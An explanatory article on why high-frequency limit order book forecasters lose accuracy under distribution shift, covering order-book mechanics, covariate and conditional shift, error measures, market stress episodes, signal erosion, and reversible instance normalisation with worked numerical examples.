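# Why high-frequency forecasters lose accuracy under distribution shift, and how well adaptation methods for time series work

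## Order books, fast time series and the kinds of distribution shift

A time series forecasting model learns from past data how recent values relate to later ones, then applies that relation to new data. This works as long as the new data come from the same probability distribution as the training data. When the two distributions differ, which is called distribution shift, the model's errors usually grow. Test data are called in-distribution if they come from the training distribution and out-of-distribution otherwise. Financial markets produce a lot of out-of-distribution data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series*, a survey by Wu, Teng and colleagues (2025), lists changes in the economy, policy and technology among the reasons why next year's market data may not resemble last year's.

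### The limit order book

The fastest market data come from limit order books. A limit order is an offer to buy or sell a given quantity at a given price or better, and a limit order book lists the outstanding limit orders for one security by price level. More than half of the world's markets use such books, according to the standard survey *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010). The bid is the highest price any buyer offers, the ask is the lowest price any seller asks, and the spread is the gap between them. The mid-price is the average of the bid and the ask.

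Here is a small order book with two price levels on each side. The prices follow a worked example by Gould and colleagues, and the quantities are in lots. A lot is the smallest amount that can be traded.

| Side | Price | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Second-best sell offer | 1.54 | 2 |
| Best sell offer (ask) | 1.53 | 3 |
| Best buy offer (bid) | 1.50 | 2 |
| Second-best buy offer | 1.49 | 1 |

With a best bid of 1.50 and a best ask of 1.53, the mid-price is (1.50 + 1.53) / 2 = 1.515. Suppose a buyer wants three lots immediately and takes everything on offer at 1.53. The best ask rises to 1.54 and the mid-price to 1.52. If the buyer instead posts a bid for three lots at 1.51, the best bid rises and the mid-price is also 1.52. The spread is 0.04 in the first case and 0.02 in the second, so the two books differ considerably despite having the same mid-price. This is one reason forecasters give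 their models the top levels of the book as well as the price.

The usual input format comes from *DeepLOB* (Zhang, Zohren and Roberts, 2018), a neural network for order books that many later studies use as a reference. Each snapshot holds the price and quantity at ten levels on each side of the book, which makes 40 values. The model receives the latest 100 snapshots, so each forecast starts from a 100-by-40 table. The window length is mostly a convention. *LOB-Based Deep Learning Models for Stock Price Trend Prediction* (Prata, Masi and colleagues, 2023) compares 15 models whose windows range from 5 to 300 snapshots.

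### Event time and clock time

Order books change in bursts. In a year of data on five London stocks, Zhang and colleagues counted about 150,000 events per stock per day. The events came 0.192 seconds apart on average, but individual gaps ranged from a fraction of a second to whole seconds. Many studies therefore use event time, in which the clock advances with each change of the book or after a fixed number of changes. *Quasi-Centralized Limit Order Books* (2015), a study of currency trading, uses a variant that advances with each arriving limit order, to help remove the irregularities that bursts of trading cause in calendar time.

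The drawback of event time is that a forecast horizon no longer has a fixed length in seconds. Schaurecker, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Event History Over Scale*, sampled three markets at every tenth message that changed the book. Ten of their steps last about half a second for Apple shares, five seconds for Bank of America and two minutes for European electricity contracts. Within one stock, ten steps cover half as many seconds if news doubles the rate of messages. Event time therefore removes part of a shift from the data before the model receives them, but a forecast in event time does not directly give the price five seconds from now.

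Some designs mix event time and clock time. *UQ-LOB* (Edward Manoharan, Baltakys and colleagues, 2026) covers seven assets on a cryptocurrency exchange, where 39 to 156 events arrive per second depending on the asset. Its input window is always 512 events, or roughly 3 to 13 seconds of trading, while its forecast horizons are 5, 10 and 15 seconds. In hourly air-quality readings and five-minute traffic counts, every step lasts equally long, so the difference between event time and clock time only matters when a method proven on such series is applied to an order book.

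### Two forecasting tasks

Some studies forecast a numerical value. In *DSLOB* (Cao, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022), a dataset from a simulated market, the target is the mid-price. Edward Manoharan and colleagues forecast the change in mid-price, in ticks (the smallest permitted price step).

The other task is to classify whether the mid-price will go up, go down or stay flat. Comparing two individual mid-prices gives noisy labels, so researchers average over several. Under the rule that Prata and colleagues used, the label is "up" if the average of the next k mid-prices is above the current one by more than a fraction θ, "down" if it is below by more than θ, and "flat" otherwise. On FI-2010, a public dataset of five Finnish stocks over ten trading days in 2010, θ is 0.002. For the small book above, whose mid-price is 1.515, a future average of 1.520 counts as up and one of 1.517 as flat.

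The choice of threshold partly determines whether a rise in volatility shows up in the labels. Schaurecker and colleagues set theirs to half the average size of the price change over the whole period they label, including the test period, which they note a live system could not do. If price moves become twice as large after some event, a threshold computed on the new period also doubles, and the share of flat labels stays about the same, whereas with a fixed θ it would drop.

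### What can change: P(x), P(y|x) and P(y)

Write x for the input window and y for the outcome. The probability of meeting a given pair is

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x),

where P(x) describes how often each kind of input occurs, and P(y|x) how likely each outcome is once the input is given. Either factor can change.

Under covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. Suppose a stock becomes popular and the quantities at every price level in its order book triple. The model now receives numbers far outside its training range, but a book with twice as much on the buying side as on the selling side is still followed by a price rise as often as the same book would have been before the change.

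Under conditional shift, P(y|x) changes. One example is a change in the relation between queue imbalance and the next move of the mid-price. Queue imbalance is (Q_bid − Q_ask) / (Q_bid + Q_ask), where Q_bid and Q_ask are the quantities at the best bid and the best ask. It lies between −1 and 1, and in the small book it is (2 − 3) / 5 = −0.2. *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book* (2015) studies how well it predicts the next move. Suppose an imbalance of 0.6 precedes a rise seven times in ten during training. Then some traders begin to post large buy orders that they intend to cancel, and the same imbalance precedes a rise only five times in ten, although the books look the same as before.

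The frequency of the outcomes, P(y), can change as well. It is the sum of P(y|x) · P(x) over all inputs, so it changes only if at least one of those factors does, and a change in P(y) is better treated as a symptom than as a separate cause. Using a single labelling rule on data from July 2021, Prata and colleagues found that 65% of the training labels were flat for Cisco and 5% for Netflix. If a model trained on Cisco were applied to Netflix, its most common prediction would almost never be right. These figures compare two stocks over the same fortnight, but with a fixed threshold, a single stock would also get fewer flat labels as its trading grew more volatile.

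Papers use different names for these shifts. Many call conditional shift "concept drift" or "concept shift", and *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* (2025) notes an older usage in which concept drift also covers changes in the inputs. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, prefer "semantic shift" and use it whether or not P(x) changes, whereas Huang, Ma and Michailidis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift*, reserve "concept shift" for cases where P(x) is stable. Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, also distinguish changes in inputs between a training period and a later one, as when electricity use grows over the years, from differences between one series and another,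 as with solar panels at two sites. For order books, these correspond to a later date and a different stock.

Huang and colleagues describe the two kinds of shift as often inextricably linked in practice. A change in P(x) is visible in the inputs as soon as they arrive, but a change in P(y|x) can't be seen until the outcomes are known. Papers that assume a fixed P(y|x), as Cao and colleagues do when they adopt the "temporal covariate shift" of an earlier method called AdaRNN, therefore exclude by assumption the shift that is harder to observe.

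### Which new data a method may use

Adaptation methods go by many names, but we can classify them well enough by which data from the new distribution they use and when they use it.

| Family | Data from the new distribution | When |
|---|---|---|
| Domain generalisation | None | Never |
| Domain adaptation | Inputs, usually without outcomes | Before the model goes into use |
| Test-time adaptation | Inputs as they arrive, in some methods also outcomes | During use, in small updates |
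| Periodic retraining | Inputs and outcomes from a recent stretch | At intervals, in a full refit |

The first two rows follow Tamang and colleagues. Domain generalisation trains a model on several source distributions in the hope that what they share will hold in the next one. Domain adaptation is more demanding because it needs inputs from the target distribution in advance. Such inputs are realistic to obtain for a stock that the model has not covered yet but whose order book is on record, but not for a sudden market shock, since no post-shock data exist beforehand.

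Test-time adaptation updates part of a deployed model using incoming data. If it learns from outcomes, it has to forecast first and update later, and Huang and colleagues stress that the outcomes always lag by the length of the forecast horizon. By the time they arrive, the regime they describe (a stretch of conditions within which the data behave alike) may have ended. Fast series have the advantage of a shorter wait. Someone forecasting Apple shares ten steps ahead waits half a second for the outcome, while someone forecasting hourly data a week ahead waits a week. Retraining has the same lag plus the interval between refits, but it can change the whole model.

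The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Edward Manoharan and colleagues keep their model's parameters fixed during use, but give it recent windows and their outcomes as input, using only windows whose outcomes are already known. The forecasts respond to new conditions without a parameter update.

### Error measures and trivial forecasts

For numerical forecasts the two common measures are the root mean squared error and the mean absolute error. With outcomes y₁, …, yₙ and forecasts ŷ₁, …, ŷₙ,

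RMSE = √( (1/n) · Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² )

MAE = (1/n) · Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

Lower is better for both mean absolute error (MAE) and root mean squared error (RMSE), but RMSE gives more weight to large errors. For example, errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 give an MAE of 2 and an RMSE of about 2.65. A few very large errors after a shock can therefore dominate RMSE while barely changing MAE.

Classification studies mostly report F1, which is 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall). For the class "up", precision is the share of "up" forecasts that are correct, and recall is the share of actual rises that the model forecast. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for up, down and flat. It ranges from 0 to 1, though some papers report it on a scale from 0 to 100.

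Macro-F1 averages over the classes because a model can get high accuracy by always predicting the most common one. On the Cisco data, a program that always answers "flat" is right 65% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.26 because it scores zero on the other two classes. Schaurecker and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 0.19 to 0.26 for the same program on their three markets at the shortest horizon. Guessing at random with the true class frequencies does slightly better. According to Edward Manoharan and colleagues, its expected F1 for each class equals that class's frequency, so its macro-F1 is one third.

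Some papers average F1 over the up and down classes only. The guesser's score then depends on how many labels are flat, and would be 0.175 on Cisco and 0.475 on Netflix. A model's score can therefore differ between two datasets even if its skill is the same. A high score also does not guarantee a profit. *Deep limit order book forecasting*, a study of NASDAQ stocks, found that strong forecasting power does not necessarily produce signals a trader can act on.

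Numerical forecasts need a trivial rival just as much, and there are two obvious ones: the average of the training data, and the last observed price. Studies usually standardise their data first, which means subtracting the training mean μ and dividing by the training standard deviation σ, as Berthelier and colleagues write it out. The training mean then becomes 0. Someone who forecasts 0 every time makes an error equal to the outcome itself, so

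RMSE = √( average of y² ) = √( variance of y ) = 1

on the training data, and about 1 on any test data from the same distribution. An RMSE near 1 on standardised data is thus what a model achieves by ignoring its input altogether. If such a model also scores near 1 after a shift, its steadiness is no sign of robustness. The constant forecast does get worse when the level of the series moves. In general its squared RMSE is the new variance plus the square of the new mean, both in standardised units, so a rise of two standard deviations with unchanged spread takes it from 1 to √5, or about 2.24.

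For a mid-price, the last price is usually a much harder baseline to beat than the training mean. Suppose the price has a standard deviation of 50 ticks over the training period and typically moves by one tick within the forecast horizon. Repeating the last price then gives an RMSE of about 0.02 in standardised units. A network with an RMSE of 0.5 comfortably beats the training mean, but its error is still 25 times that of repeating the last price. The last-price forecast also adjusts automatically to any new price level, so a jump increases its error only while the jump is happening. When the target is the change in price, the two baselines nearly coincide, because repeating the last price means forecasting zero change, and the average change over a few seconds is close to zero.

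## How a change in the data becomes forecast error

After a shift, forecasts can get worse because the model has become wrong or because the outcome has become harder to predict. Let f(x) be the forecast of a trained model, and let m(x) be the average outcome that follows input x under the new conditions. No forecast based on x alone has a lower mean squared error than m(x). The trained model's mean squared error is the sum of two terms:

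E[(y − f(x))²] = E[(y − m(x))²] + E[(m(x) − f(x))²]

The y − m(x) term is noise that remains however good the model is. The m(x) − f(x) term is the gap between the trained model's forecast and the best forecast, and an adaptation method that uses the same inputs can reduce only this gap. *Trading with the Devil* (Zhang, 2025) uses the common terms aleatory uncertainty for the noise and epistemic uncertainty for the error a better model could remove.

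Six kinds of change in the data matter for high-frequency forecasters. Some can occur in any time series, while others occur only in markets, or only in markets with an order book.

| Change | Effect on the forecast | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Level or scale leaves the training range | Widens the gap to the best forecast | Any time series |
| Relation between inputs and outcome changes | Widens the gap | Any time series; the link from book to price exists only in order books |
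| Noise rises | Raises the error of every forecast | Any time series |
| Volatility changes while the label threshold stays fixed | Changes the frequencies of up, down and flat | Any classification with a fixed cut-off |
| Event clock speeds up | Input window and horizon cover less time | Series sampled in event time |
| Traders act on a signal | Changes the relation between signal and outcome | Markets at any speed |

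### A worked example

Take a series that drifts back towards its mean after each disturbance:

x(t+1) = μ + φ · (x(t) − μ) + ε(t+1)

Here μ is the mean, φ is the persistence (the share of a deviation from the mean that remains after one step), and ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A model trained on a long stretch of data with μ = 100 and φ = 0.9 learns both values, so its forecast h steps ahead is 100 + 0.9^h · (x − 100), where x is the latest value.

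Now the mean moves to 104 and nothing else changes. When x = 104, the series is at its new mean, so the right forecast is 104 at every horizon. The model still forecasts a return towards 100, giving 100 + 0.9 · 4 = 103.6 one step ahead and 100 + 0.9^10 · 4 ≈ 101.4 ten steps ahead. The error is (1 − φ^h) · 4 for every x, so it grows from 0.4 at one step to 2.6 at ten steps and approaches 4 at long horizons. Short-horizon forecasts have smaller errors because they stay close to the last observed value, which has already moved.

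Recentring the model, here by replacing 100 with 104 in the formula, removes this error completely. The example changes P(y|x), so it is not strictly a covariate shift. An x of 104 used to be followed by 103.6 on average and is now followed by 104 on average. If the series had only reached 104 more often while still returning to 100, the model would have remained correct.

That depends on the model having the right form everywhere. A neural network's training data do not determine its output for values outside those data, so even a pure covariate shift can make a network's errors large. Results from Berthelier and colleagues indicate how much error a wrong level and scale can add. They tested a transformer on hourly electricity use, for customers and dates outside the training data. Its mean squared error was 23.55 when they scaled its inputs by the training mean and standard deviation, and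 0.93 when they scaled each window by its own. On hourly road traffic, the same change made the forecasts slightly worse, so level and scale were evidently not the main problem there.

In the next case, the mean is back at 100 and persistence falls from 0.9 to 0.5. When x is two units above the mean, the model forecasts a deviation of 0.9 · 2 = 1.8 for the next step, but the correct forecast is 0.5 · 2 = 1.0. Recentring does not help because the model already has the correct mean. Monitoring the average error does not detect the change, because the model forecasts too high when x is above the mean and too low when x is below it, and these errors cancel.

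In the last case, the persistence returns to its original value and the noise doubles. The model's parameters are now correct, but its one-step RMSE still doubles from 1 to 2. The table gives the RMSE for each case after the series has settled into its new conditions.

| Conditions | Trained model, 1 step | Best forecast, 1 step | Trained model, 10 steps | Best forecast, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
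| As in training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.15 | 2.15 |
| Mean 104 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 3.38 | 2.15 |
| Persistence 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.22 | 1.15 |
| Noise doubled | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.30 | 4.30 |

Doubled noise gives the highest RMSE of the three changes at both horizons, but it is the only one that does not make the model wrong. Lower persistence does make the model wrong, yet it reduces the ten-step RMSE from 2.15 to 1.22 because the series strays less from its mean. Detecting whether a model has become wrong therefore requires comparing it with a model fitted to the new data, or at least with a trivial forecast. Always forecasting the mean gives an RMSE of 2.29 before the noise doubles and 4.59 after, and the trained model's one-step RMSE is 44% of that in both cases.

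Noise can also damage a model later, if the noisy stretch enters its next training set. Doubling the noise quadruples even a correct model's average squared error, so the noisy time steps dominate a squared-error loss. *Selective Learning for Deep Time Series Forecasting* (2025) tests a remedy on eight datasets with readings between ten minutes and a week apart. During training, the method drops time steps whose errors are erratic or that a small reference model also fails to fit. Forecasts improved in all 192 combinations of model, dataset and horizon. Mean squared error fell by an average of 37.4% for an older transformer that overfits easily and 6.5% for a newer one. The risk for a market forecaster is that the dropped time steps may include the only shock in the training data.

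### Labels and clocks in order-book data

The model in the example forecasts a number. If a model instead classifies the next move as up, down or flat, a change in volatility alone can make it less accurate. Suppose that price changes over the forecast horizon follow a normal distribution with mean zero, and that a change is labelled flat if it is smaller than one standard deviation of the changes in calm trading. In calm trading, 68% of the labels are then flat, and about 16% each are up and down. If volatility doubles and the threshold stays fixed, 38% are flat and 31% each are up and down.

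A trained classifier's predictions depend on how often each label occurred in its training data. Suppose a certain order-book imbalance is twice as common before rises as before flat stretches, and rare before falls. In calm trading there are 4.3 flat labels for every rise, so after this imbalance "flat" is still about twice as likely as "up" and is the correct prediction. When volatility doubles, there are only 1.24 flat labels for every rise. If the imbalance is still twice as common before rises, "up" is now more likely by 1.6 to 1. The classifier still predicts "flat", even though it has lost no information about the direction of the price. Defining "flat" with a threshold that grows with the size of price changes, as Schaurecker and colleagues do, largely avoids this problem.

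The event clock causes a different error. Suppose the series in the example is a quantity in an order book that changes ten times per second. A deviation from the mean shrinks to 0.9 of its size with each event, and so to 0.35 within a second. Then news raises the rate to 100 events per second. If deviations still take as many seconds to fade as before, 90% of a deviation is left after ten events, which now take only a tenth of a second. When the series is two units above its mean, the model forecasts a deviation of 0.7 ten events ahead, but the correct forecast is 1.8. In event time this looks exactly like a rise in persistence, although deviations fade as fast as before in clock time. If deviations instead shrink by the same fraction with each event, however quickly events arrive, the model stays correct. Real order books presumably mix the two, since trading programs react to events while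 people and scheduled announcements follow the clock.

The input window also covers less time when the order book updates faster. DeepLOB's 100 snapshots cover about 19 seconds at the average update rate of the London stocks it was trained on, and would cover about two seconds at ten times that rate.

Such jumps in activity do happen, at least for a few minutes. *Order Flow Imbalances and Amplification of Price Movements* (Dobrev, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines futures on ten-year US Treasury notes in April 2025, when the US government announced and then partly postponed new import tariffs. On 7 April, within five minutes of a rumour that the tariffs would be paused, trading volume rose to roughly ten times the previous month's average for that time of day. When the actual pause came two days later, volume was for ten minutes about eight times the average.

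Speed-ups that last for days are smaller. CME Group's *Reassessing liquidity beyond order book depth* reports that the rate at which S&P 500 futures orders were filled at the stock market's opening was about 68% higher in the week of 7 April 2025 than in a calm week in March. CME Group's *Alternative Liquidity Measures* found that the rate about doubled in December 2018, another volatile month. These figures only roughly indicate how much an event clock sped up, because volumes and fill rates count only trades, while the clock also advances with new and cancelled orders.

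### What a shock does to a real order book

In March 2020, as fear of COVID-19 grew, trading conditions worsened sharply in the market for US Treasury securities, normally one of the most liquid in the world. Fleming and Ruela measured the decline in an April 2020 post on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog. They reconstructed the order book of BrokerTec, the main electronic platform on which dealers trade Treasuries, and compared the worst days of March with the average since the 2007–09 financial crisis.

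| Measure, relative to the post-crisis average | 5-year note | 10-year note | 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widest bid-ask spread | 1.5 times | 2 times | over 6 times |
| Lowest depth at the best prices | about 10% | about 10% | 38% |
| Highest price impact of trades | 5 to 6 times | 5 to 6 times | 5 to 6 times |

The 30-year bond had by far the widest spread relative to normal, but the shorter notes lost more of their depth. If each of the three securities had its own forecaster, the same shock would have exposed each forecaster to a different shift.

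The chain of events starts when prices become more volatile. Market makers (traders who continuously post both buy and sell orders) then cut their exposure just when other investors most want to trade, as Dobrev and colleagues describe. Fewer orders remain in the order book, so incoming trades use up those at the best prices and fill at worse ones. Fleming and Ruela point out that this illiquidity adds to volatility, which can start a spiral.

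Dobrev and Meldrum (2020), in *What Do Quoted Spreads Tell Us About Machine Trading*, examined trading in the ten-year note at millisecond resolution. On 21 February, a fairly typical day, the spread alternated between two values one tick apart, and the trades within a millisecond almost never exceeded the quantity on offer near the top of the book. On 13 March, trades at times far exceeded the posted quantities, prices jumped across gaps, and the spread swung between one tick and more than ten. They infer that dealers and high-speed trading firms were refilling the book too slowly to keep up with trades, probably because they had scaled back their market making.

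Training data from days like 21 February contain only two values of the spread, so a spread of ten ticks is far outside the range the model was trained on. Depth moves less far outside its range, because it cannot fall below zero and an active order book briefly has little depth at the best price even on calm days.

The link between order flow and price also changes. In the small order book from the previous section, a purchase of three lots at 1.53 moves the mid-price from 1.515 to 1.52, because the next sell offer is at 1.54. If the next offer were at 1.60, the same purchase would move the mid-price to 1.55, seven times as far. *Liquidity Crisis, Granularity of the Order Book and Price Fluctuations* (2009) describes this as the general difference between a full book and a sparse one. The price-impact figures for March 2020 show the effect in real data. Price impact is the slope of a line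 that relates price changes to net order flow, which is buyer-initiated volume minus seller-initiated volume. If the slope is five times as steep as in training, a model that relies on order flow alone predicts only a fifth of the actual price move.

Whether this counts as covariate or conditional shift depends on the model's inputs. For a model that sees only order flow, P(y|x) has changed. A model that also sees depth could in principle have learned from earlier days with little depth that the same flow then moves the price further, so for that model the shock is mainly an unusual input. There is some evidence that this relation is regular enough to learn. Brandt and Kavajecz (2004), in *Price Discovery in the U.S. Treasury Market*, found that order flow affects yields most when liquidity is low. Fleming (2025), in *How Has Treasury Market Liquidity Fared in 2025?*, found that during the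 tariff shock of April 2025 liquidity worsened briefly but kept roughly its usual relation to volatility. However, these relations hold within the same day or minute, and a forecaster needs a relation between the current order book and later prices.

Trading volume is a poor predictor of price movements. Volume surged by similar amounts on 7 and 9 April 2025, but on 7 April the price dropped suddenly and took about 15 minutes to recover, while on 9 April it moved within a much narrower range. Dobrev and colleagues found that the cumulative imbalance between buying and selling was two to three times larger on 7 April.

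The mix of orders changes as well as the speed at which they arrive. *Market reaction to temporary liquidity crises and the permanent market impact* measured the rate of each kind of order at different spreads. As the spread widens, trades become rarer, while new limit orders inside the spread become much more frequent because they gain priority at a good price. *Limit-order book resiliency after effective market orders* (2016) found that after a large market order in a Chinese stock, the flow of limit orders rises within a minute and takes up to 30 minutes to return to normal. Ten event steps after a shock may therefore contain mostly attempts to refill the book, whereas ten steps in calm trading would contain more trades.

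The parts of a shock also arrive at different times. BrokerTec's busiest day was 3 March 2020, but the ten-year and 30-year spreads peaked on 13 March. Peng, Hu and colleagues (2021) found that liquidity in soybean futures began to deteriorate on the night of 12 February, two weeks before prices began to fall sharply. Depth in soybean futures fell by half during the episode. The shock hit some markets harder than others. Dobrev and Meldrum report that spreads widened more in currency futures than in most Treasury futures, and stayed fairly stable in oil futures.

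The disturbance in April 2025 was shorter. Dyer and Fleming, in *Treasury Market Liquidity Since April 2025* (2026), found that price impact jumped after the tariff announcement of 2 April and quickly reverted, and that spreads narrowed again after the tariff pause on 9 April. A forecaster that had fully adjusted to the stressed market would soon have lost accuracy again.

### Order-book regimes

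*Latent Continuum of Regimes in Limit Order Book Dynamics* (Thawait, 2026) found that EURO STOXX 50 futures moved along a continuum between calm and stress from 2022 to 2025, rather than switching between separate regimes, as such episodes are commonly described. Thawait summarised each window of 30, 45 or 60 seconds by the variances and covariances of 15 order-book variables, then looked for gaps between groups of windows. There were almost no gaps. The windows formed one connected cloud, with about 84% of the variation along a single direction. Thawait calls this direction a stress dial because a window's position along it has a correlation of about 0.5 with an index of expected stock-market volatility. The direction hardly changed from year to year, though the market's position on it did.

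If this is right, regime labels divide a continuous scale into bands, and narrow bands should transfer poorly to later data. Thawait found this in 30-second data. Adding the average volatility of four broad bands improved volatility forecasts for later years. With 27 bands, the gain disappeared under one of the two distance measures. Under the other, the bands still improved forecasts slightly overall but made them worse in 2025. The continuous position on the scale remained predictive.

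The single direction, however, dominates only in the original units. When Thawait standardised each coordinate, that direction's share fell to between 26% and 29%. The analysis also left out about a fifth of all windows, including the first and last half-hours of trading and the time around European Central Bank announcements, when one would expect the most abrupt changes. It covers only one contract, in years without a market shock like that of March 2020.

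Two of the findings matter for adaptation. Deviations from the usual stress level shrank by half within 5 to 15 minutes, so a method that needs an hour of new data will often adapt to conditions that have already passed. The average quoted spread was also about 20% narrower in the most stressed periods than in the calmest, even though depth fell and price impact rose. In the Treasury market in March 2020, stress widened the spread, so a detector that uses only the spread would classify one of these two kinds of stress as stress and the other as calm.

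### Erosion of signals by trading

Forecasts can also change the market they predict. If many traders learn that a certain pattern precedes a price rise, they buy as soon as the pattern appears. The price then rises at once, so little of the rise is left to predict. For a deployed model, this is a conditional shift, because the same pattern is no longer followed by the same price change.

Most of the measured evidence comes from daily data. A 2014 study found that the daily profits from known stock-market anomalies had essentially vanished since the early 2000s, and McLean and Pontiff found in 2016 that returns from an anomaly decline after academics publish it. *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026), which summarises both results, reports profits from an AI agent's daily forecasts in 2025 and 2026, so the decline is evidently not universal.

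*AlphaAgent* (Tang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) reports that traditional stock-picking signals lost much of their predictive power over five years. It attributes the loss to crowding, where too many investors use the same signal, and to overfitting. An overfitted signal never had the power it showed in the historical data, so it appears to weaken even if nobody traded on it.

*Is Trend Still Your Friend?* (Kurth, Eisler and colleagues, 2026) went furthest in separating the possible causes. They studied trend following, which means buying what has recently risen and selling what has recently fallen, in about 100 futures contracts. They measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its standard deviation. The ratio fell from 0.84 in 1995–2009 to 0.12 in 2009–2025 for the fastest of four rules, which reacts to trends over days to weeks. It fell from 0.70 to 0.40 for the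 slowest rule, but that drop is within the margins of error.

Crowding explains these data poorly. The money in trend-following funds peaked in 2022, long after the fast rules had stopped making money. Kurth and colleagues estimate that the funds' own trading costs lowered the Sharpe ratio by only about 0.1. They also recalculated the returns without costs and with trades at the same day's closing price. The fast rules still earned nothing after 2008, so the signal itself had weakened.

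The fall in the Sharpe ratio varied with the size of the tick relative to daily volatility. The ratio fell from about 0.8 to roughly zero where ticks were relatively small, but only from about 1.4 to between 1.0 and 1.2 where they were large. Before 2011, a book imbalance toward the buying side in small-tick contracts went with lower returns over the same five minutes. That relation has since almost disappeared, while the relation between trade imbalance and returns has stayed about the same. This change was again measured within one interval, not from one interval to the next.

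Kurth and colleagues reverse the usual explanation by proposing that trend followers had sustained the trends, because their purchases pushed rising prices up further. When high-speed market makers began to withdraw orders ahead of these purchases, trading fast trends became too expensive in the thin order books of small-tick contracts. The trend followers left, and the trends weakened. Kurth and colleagues present this as an interpretation, and the data do not prove it. If it is correct, a signal can fade because traders stop acting on it, so counting its users would not show whether it is about to fail.

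Claims about how quickly AI erodes signals rest on much less. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, derive a formula for the half-life of a signal:

half-life = ln 2 / (θ + δ)

θ is the monthly rate at which the signal would fade without AI-driven trading, and δ is the extra rate that such trading adds. With θ = 0.012 and no AI, the half-life is 58 months. The paper's headline half-life of 18 months requires a total rate of 0.0385, about two thirds of which would come from AI. That share follows from assumed values for how many institutions use AI and how similar their signals are. The 18-month figure is a conjecture because the paper's empirical evidence comes from simulations calibrated to real filings. Zhang's suggestion that a pretrained forecaster's advantage shrinks as more traders build on the same model is also a conjecture.

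The literature often calls erosion "alpha decay", but *Temporal Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (T-KAN) for High-Frequency Limit Order Book Forecasting* (2026) uses the term for the loss of predictive power at longer forecast horizons. A model can lose little predictive power at longer horizons and still depend on a signal that disappears a year later.

Erosion is also hard to see in the usual error measures. Suppose the price change has a variance of 1 and a signal explains 1% of it. A model that uses the signal correctly has an RMSE of √0.99 ≈ 0.995. If the signal then stops predicting the price change while the total variance stays the same, the model's forecasts add 0.01 to the variance of its errors, and its RMSE becomes √1.01 ≈ 1.005. The model is now worse than forecasting no change, but its RMSE has risen by only 1%.

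## Rescaling each input window by its own statistics

When the mean of the example series jumped from 100 to 104, putting the new mean into the model's formula removed the whole error. A deployed model is not given the new mean, but its input window provides an estimate. Instance normalisation uses this estimate by rescaling each window with the window's own mean and standard deviation, whereas ordinary standardisation uses those of the training data. *Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting against Distribution Shift* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced the most widely used version, reversible instance normalisation (RevIN).

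For a window x with mean μ_x and standard deviation σ_x, and a forecasting network F, RevIN computes

x̃ = α · (x − μ_x) / σ_x + β

ŷ = σ_x · (F(x̃) − β) / α + μ_x

The first line standardises the window, then applies a scale α and an offset β. The model learns these two numbers in training and uses the same ones for every window. The network forecasts from x̃, and the second line undoes both steps in reverse order to return the forecast to the original units.

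The window 98, 102, 98, 102 has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 2. With α = 1 and β = 0, the network receives −1, 1, −1, 1. If it forecasts −1, the final forecast is 100 − 2 = 98. The window 102, 106, 102, 106 gives the network the same four numbers, so it again forecasts −1, and the final forecast is 104 − 2 = 102.

### A jump in level and a change in persistence

In the example series, a network trained at a persistence of 0.9 learns to shrink the standardised deviation of the latest value by 0.9 per step. Back in the original units, its forecast h steps ahead is

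μ_x + 0.9^h · (x − μ_x)

where x is now the latest value. This is the old model with the window's mean in place of 100. Once the window contains only data from after the jump, μ_x is close to 104 and the forecast is right again. While half the window still predates the jump, μ_x is about 102 and half of the error remains. DeepLOB's input window refills in about 19 seconds on average, so a pure change of level would do little damage after that, without any retraining.

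Rescaling does not correct for the fall in persistence from 0.9 to 0.5. The mean stays at 100, so when the series is two units above it, the model still forecasts a deviation of 1.8 for the next step, although the correct forecast is 1.0. The window's standard deviation falls from about 2.3 to 1.2, but this has no effect because the model divides by it before forecasting and multiplies by it afterwards. A network could detect the new persistence from the shape of the window only if its training data had contained a range of persistences.

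The table compares the RMSE of the two models, using a window of 100 values that lies entirely within the new conditions.

| Conditions | Fixed mean of 100, 1 step | Window's own mean, 1 step | Fixed mean of 100, 10 steps | Window's own mean, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.15 | 2.24 |
| Mean 104 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 3.38 | 2.24 |
| Persistence 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
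| Noise doubled | 2.00 | 2.01 | 4.30 | 4.48 |

Rescaling makes forecasts slightly less accurate when the distribution has not changed. Neighbouring values in the series are so similar that the average of 100 of them typically misses the true mean by about one unit, which raises the ten-step RMSE from 2.15 to 2.24. A longer window would estimate the mean better but would take longer to fill with new values after a jump.

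### Why a pure change of level costs nothing

The RMSE with the window's own mean is the same whether the series varies around 100 or 104. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, prove the general result, which they adapt from work on image denoising. Let m(x) and s(x) be the mean and standard deviation of the window, with s(x) above zero, and let g be any function. Take a forecaster of the form

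f(x) = s(x) · g(z) + m(x), where z = (x − m(x)) / s(x)

RevIN has this form, because α and β are constants and can count as part of g. The claim is that for every a > 0 and every b,

f(ax + b) = a · f(x) + b

For the proof, write m and s for the mean and standard deviation of the original window. Multiplying every value by a and adding b turns the mean into a · m + b and the standard deviation into a · s. Standardising removes both changes, so z and g(z) stay as they were. Converting g(z) back with the new mean and deviation gives

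(a · s) · g(z) + (a · m + b) = a · (s · g(z) + m) + b

The bracket on the right is the original forecast, which proves the claim.

If the inputs and outcomes all rise by any constant b, the forecast also rises by b and the error stays the same. If they all double, the error doubles, but so does the error of a forecast that repeats the last price.

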